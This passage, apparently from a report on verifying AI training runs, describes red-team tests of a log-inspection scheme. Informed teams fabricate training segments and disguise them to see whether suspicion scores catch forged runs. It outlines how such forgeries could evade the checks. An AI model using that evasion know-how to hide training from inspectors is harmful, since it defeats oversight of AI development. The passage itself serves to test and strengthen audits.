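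The test takes a manageable amount of compute if the organisers don't require complete forged runs. The corrected weight change compares a segment with its ten nearest neighbours, so a team can start from an honest checkpoint, fabricate one segment and train honestly for five more. Ten such trials take about 60 segments' worth of training, or 6% of the run, plus the replays and any compute the informed team uses for disguise. The inspector should still see some complete runs, since short trials can't test whether the whole log is consistent.

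Planted tests measure the chance of catching each kind of cheater, but they can't measure p, the probability that a real cheater is crude. The best split depends on p, so the inspector still has to estimate it. The informed team's record of effort helps with this. If the team needed only a day and a few segments' worth of computing to avoid every flag, the inspector should assume that any serious cheater will do the same.

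An informed team's success proves that the suspicion scores can be beaten, but its failure is weaker evidence that they work, because the team may be less skilled than a developer with a forbidden run to hide. The organisers can narrow this gap in skill by giving the team several rounds and showing it the results of each audit before the next, since a real developer would also learn from repeated inspections. They should repeat the test whenever the score formula changes or developers adopt a new optimizer, because either can change which segments are flagged.
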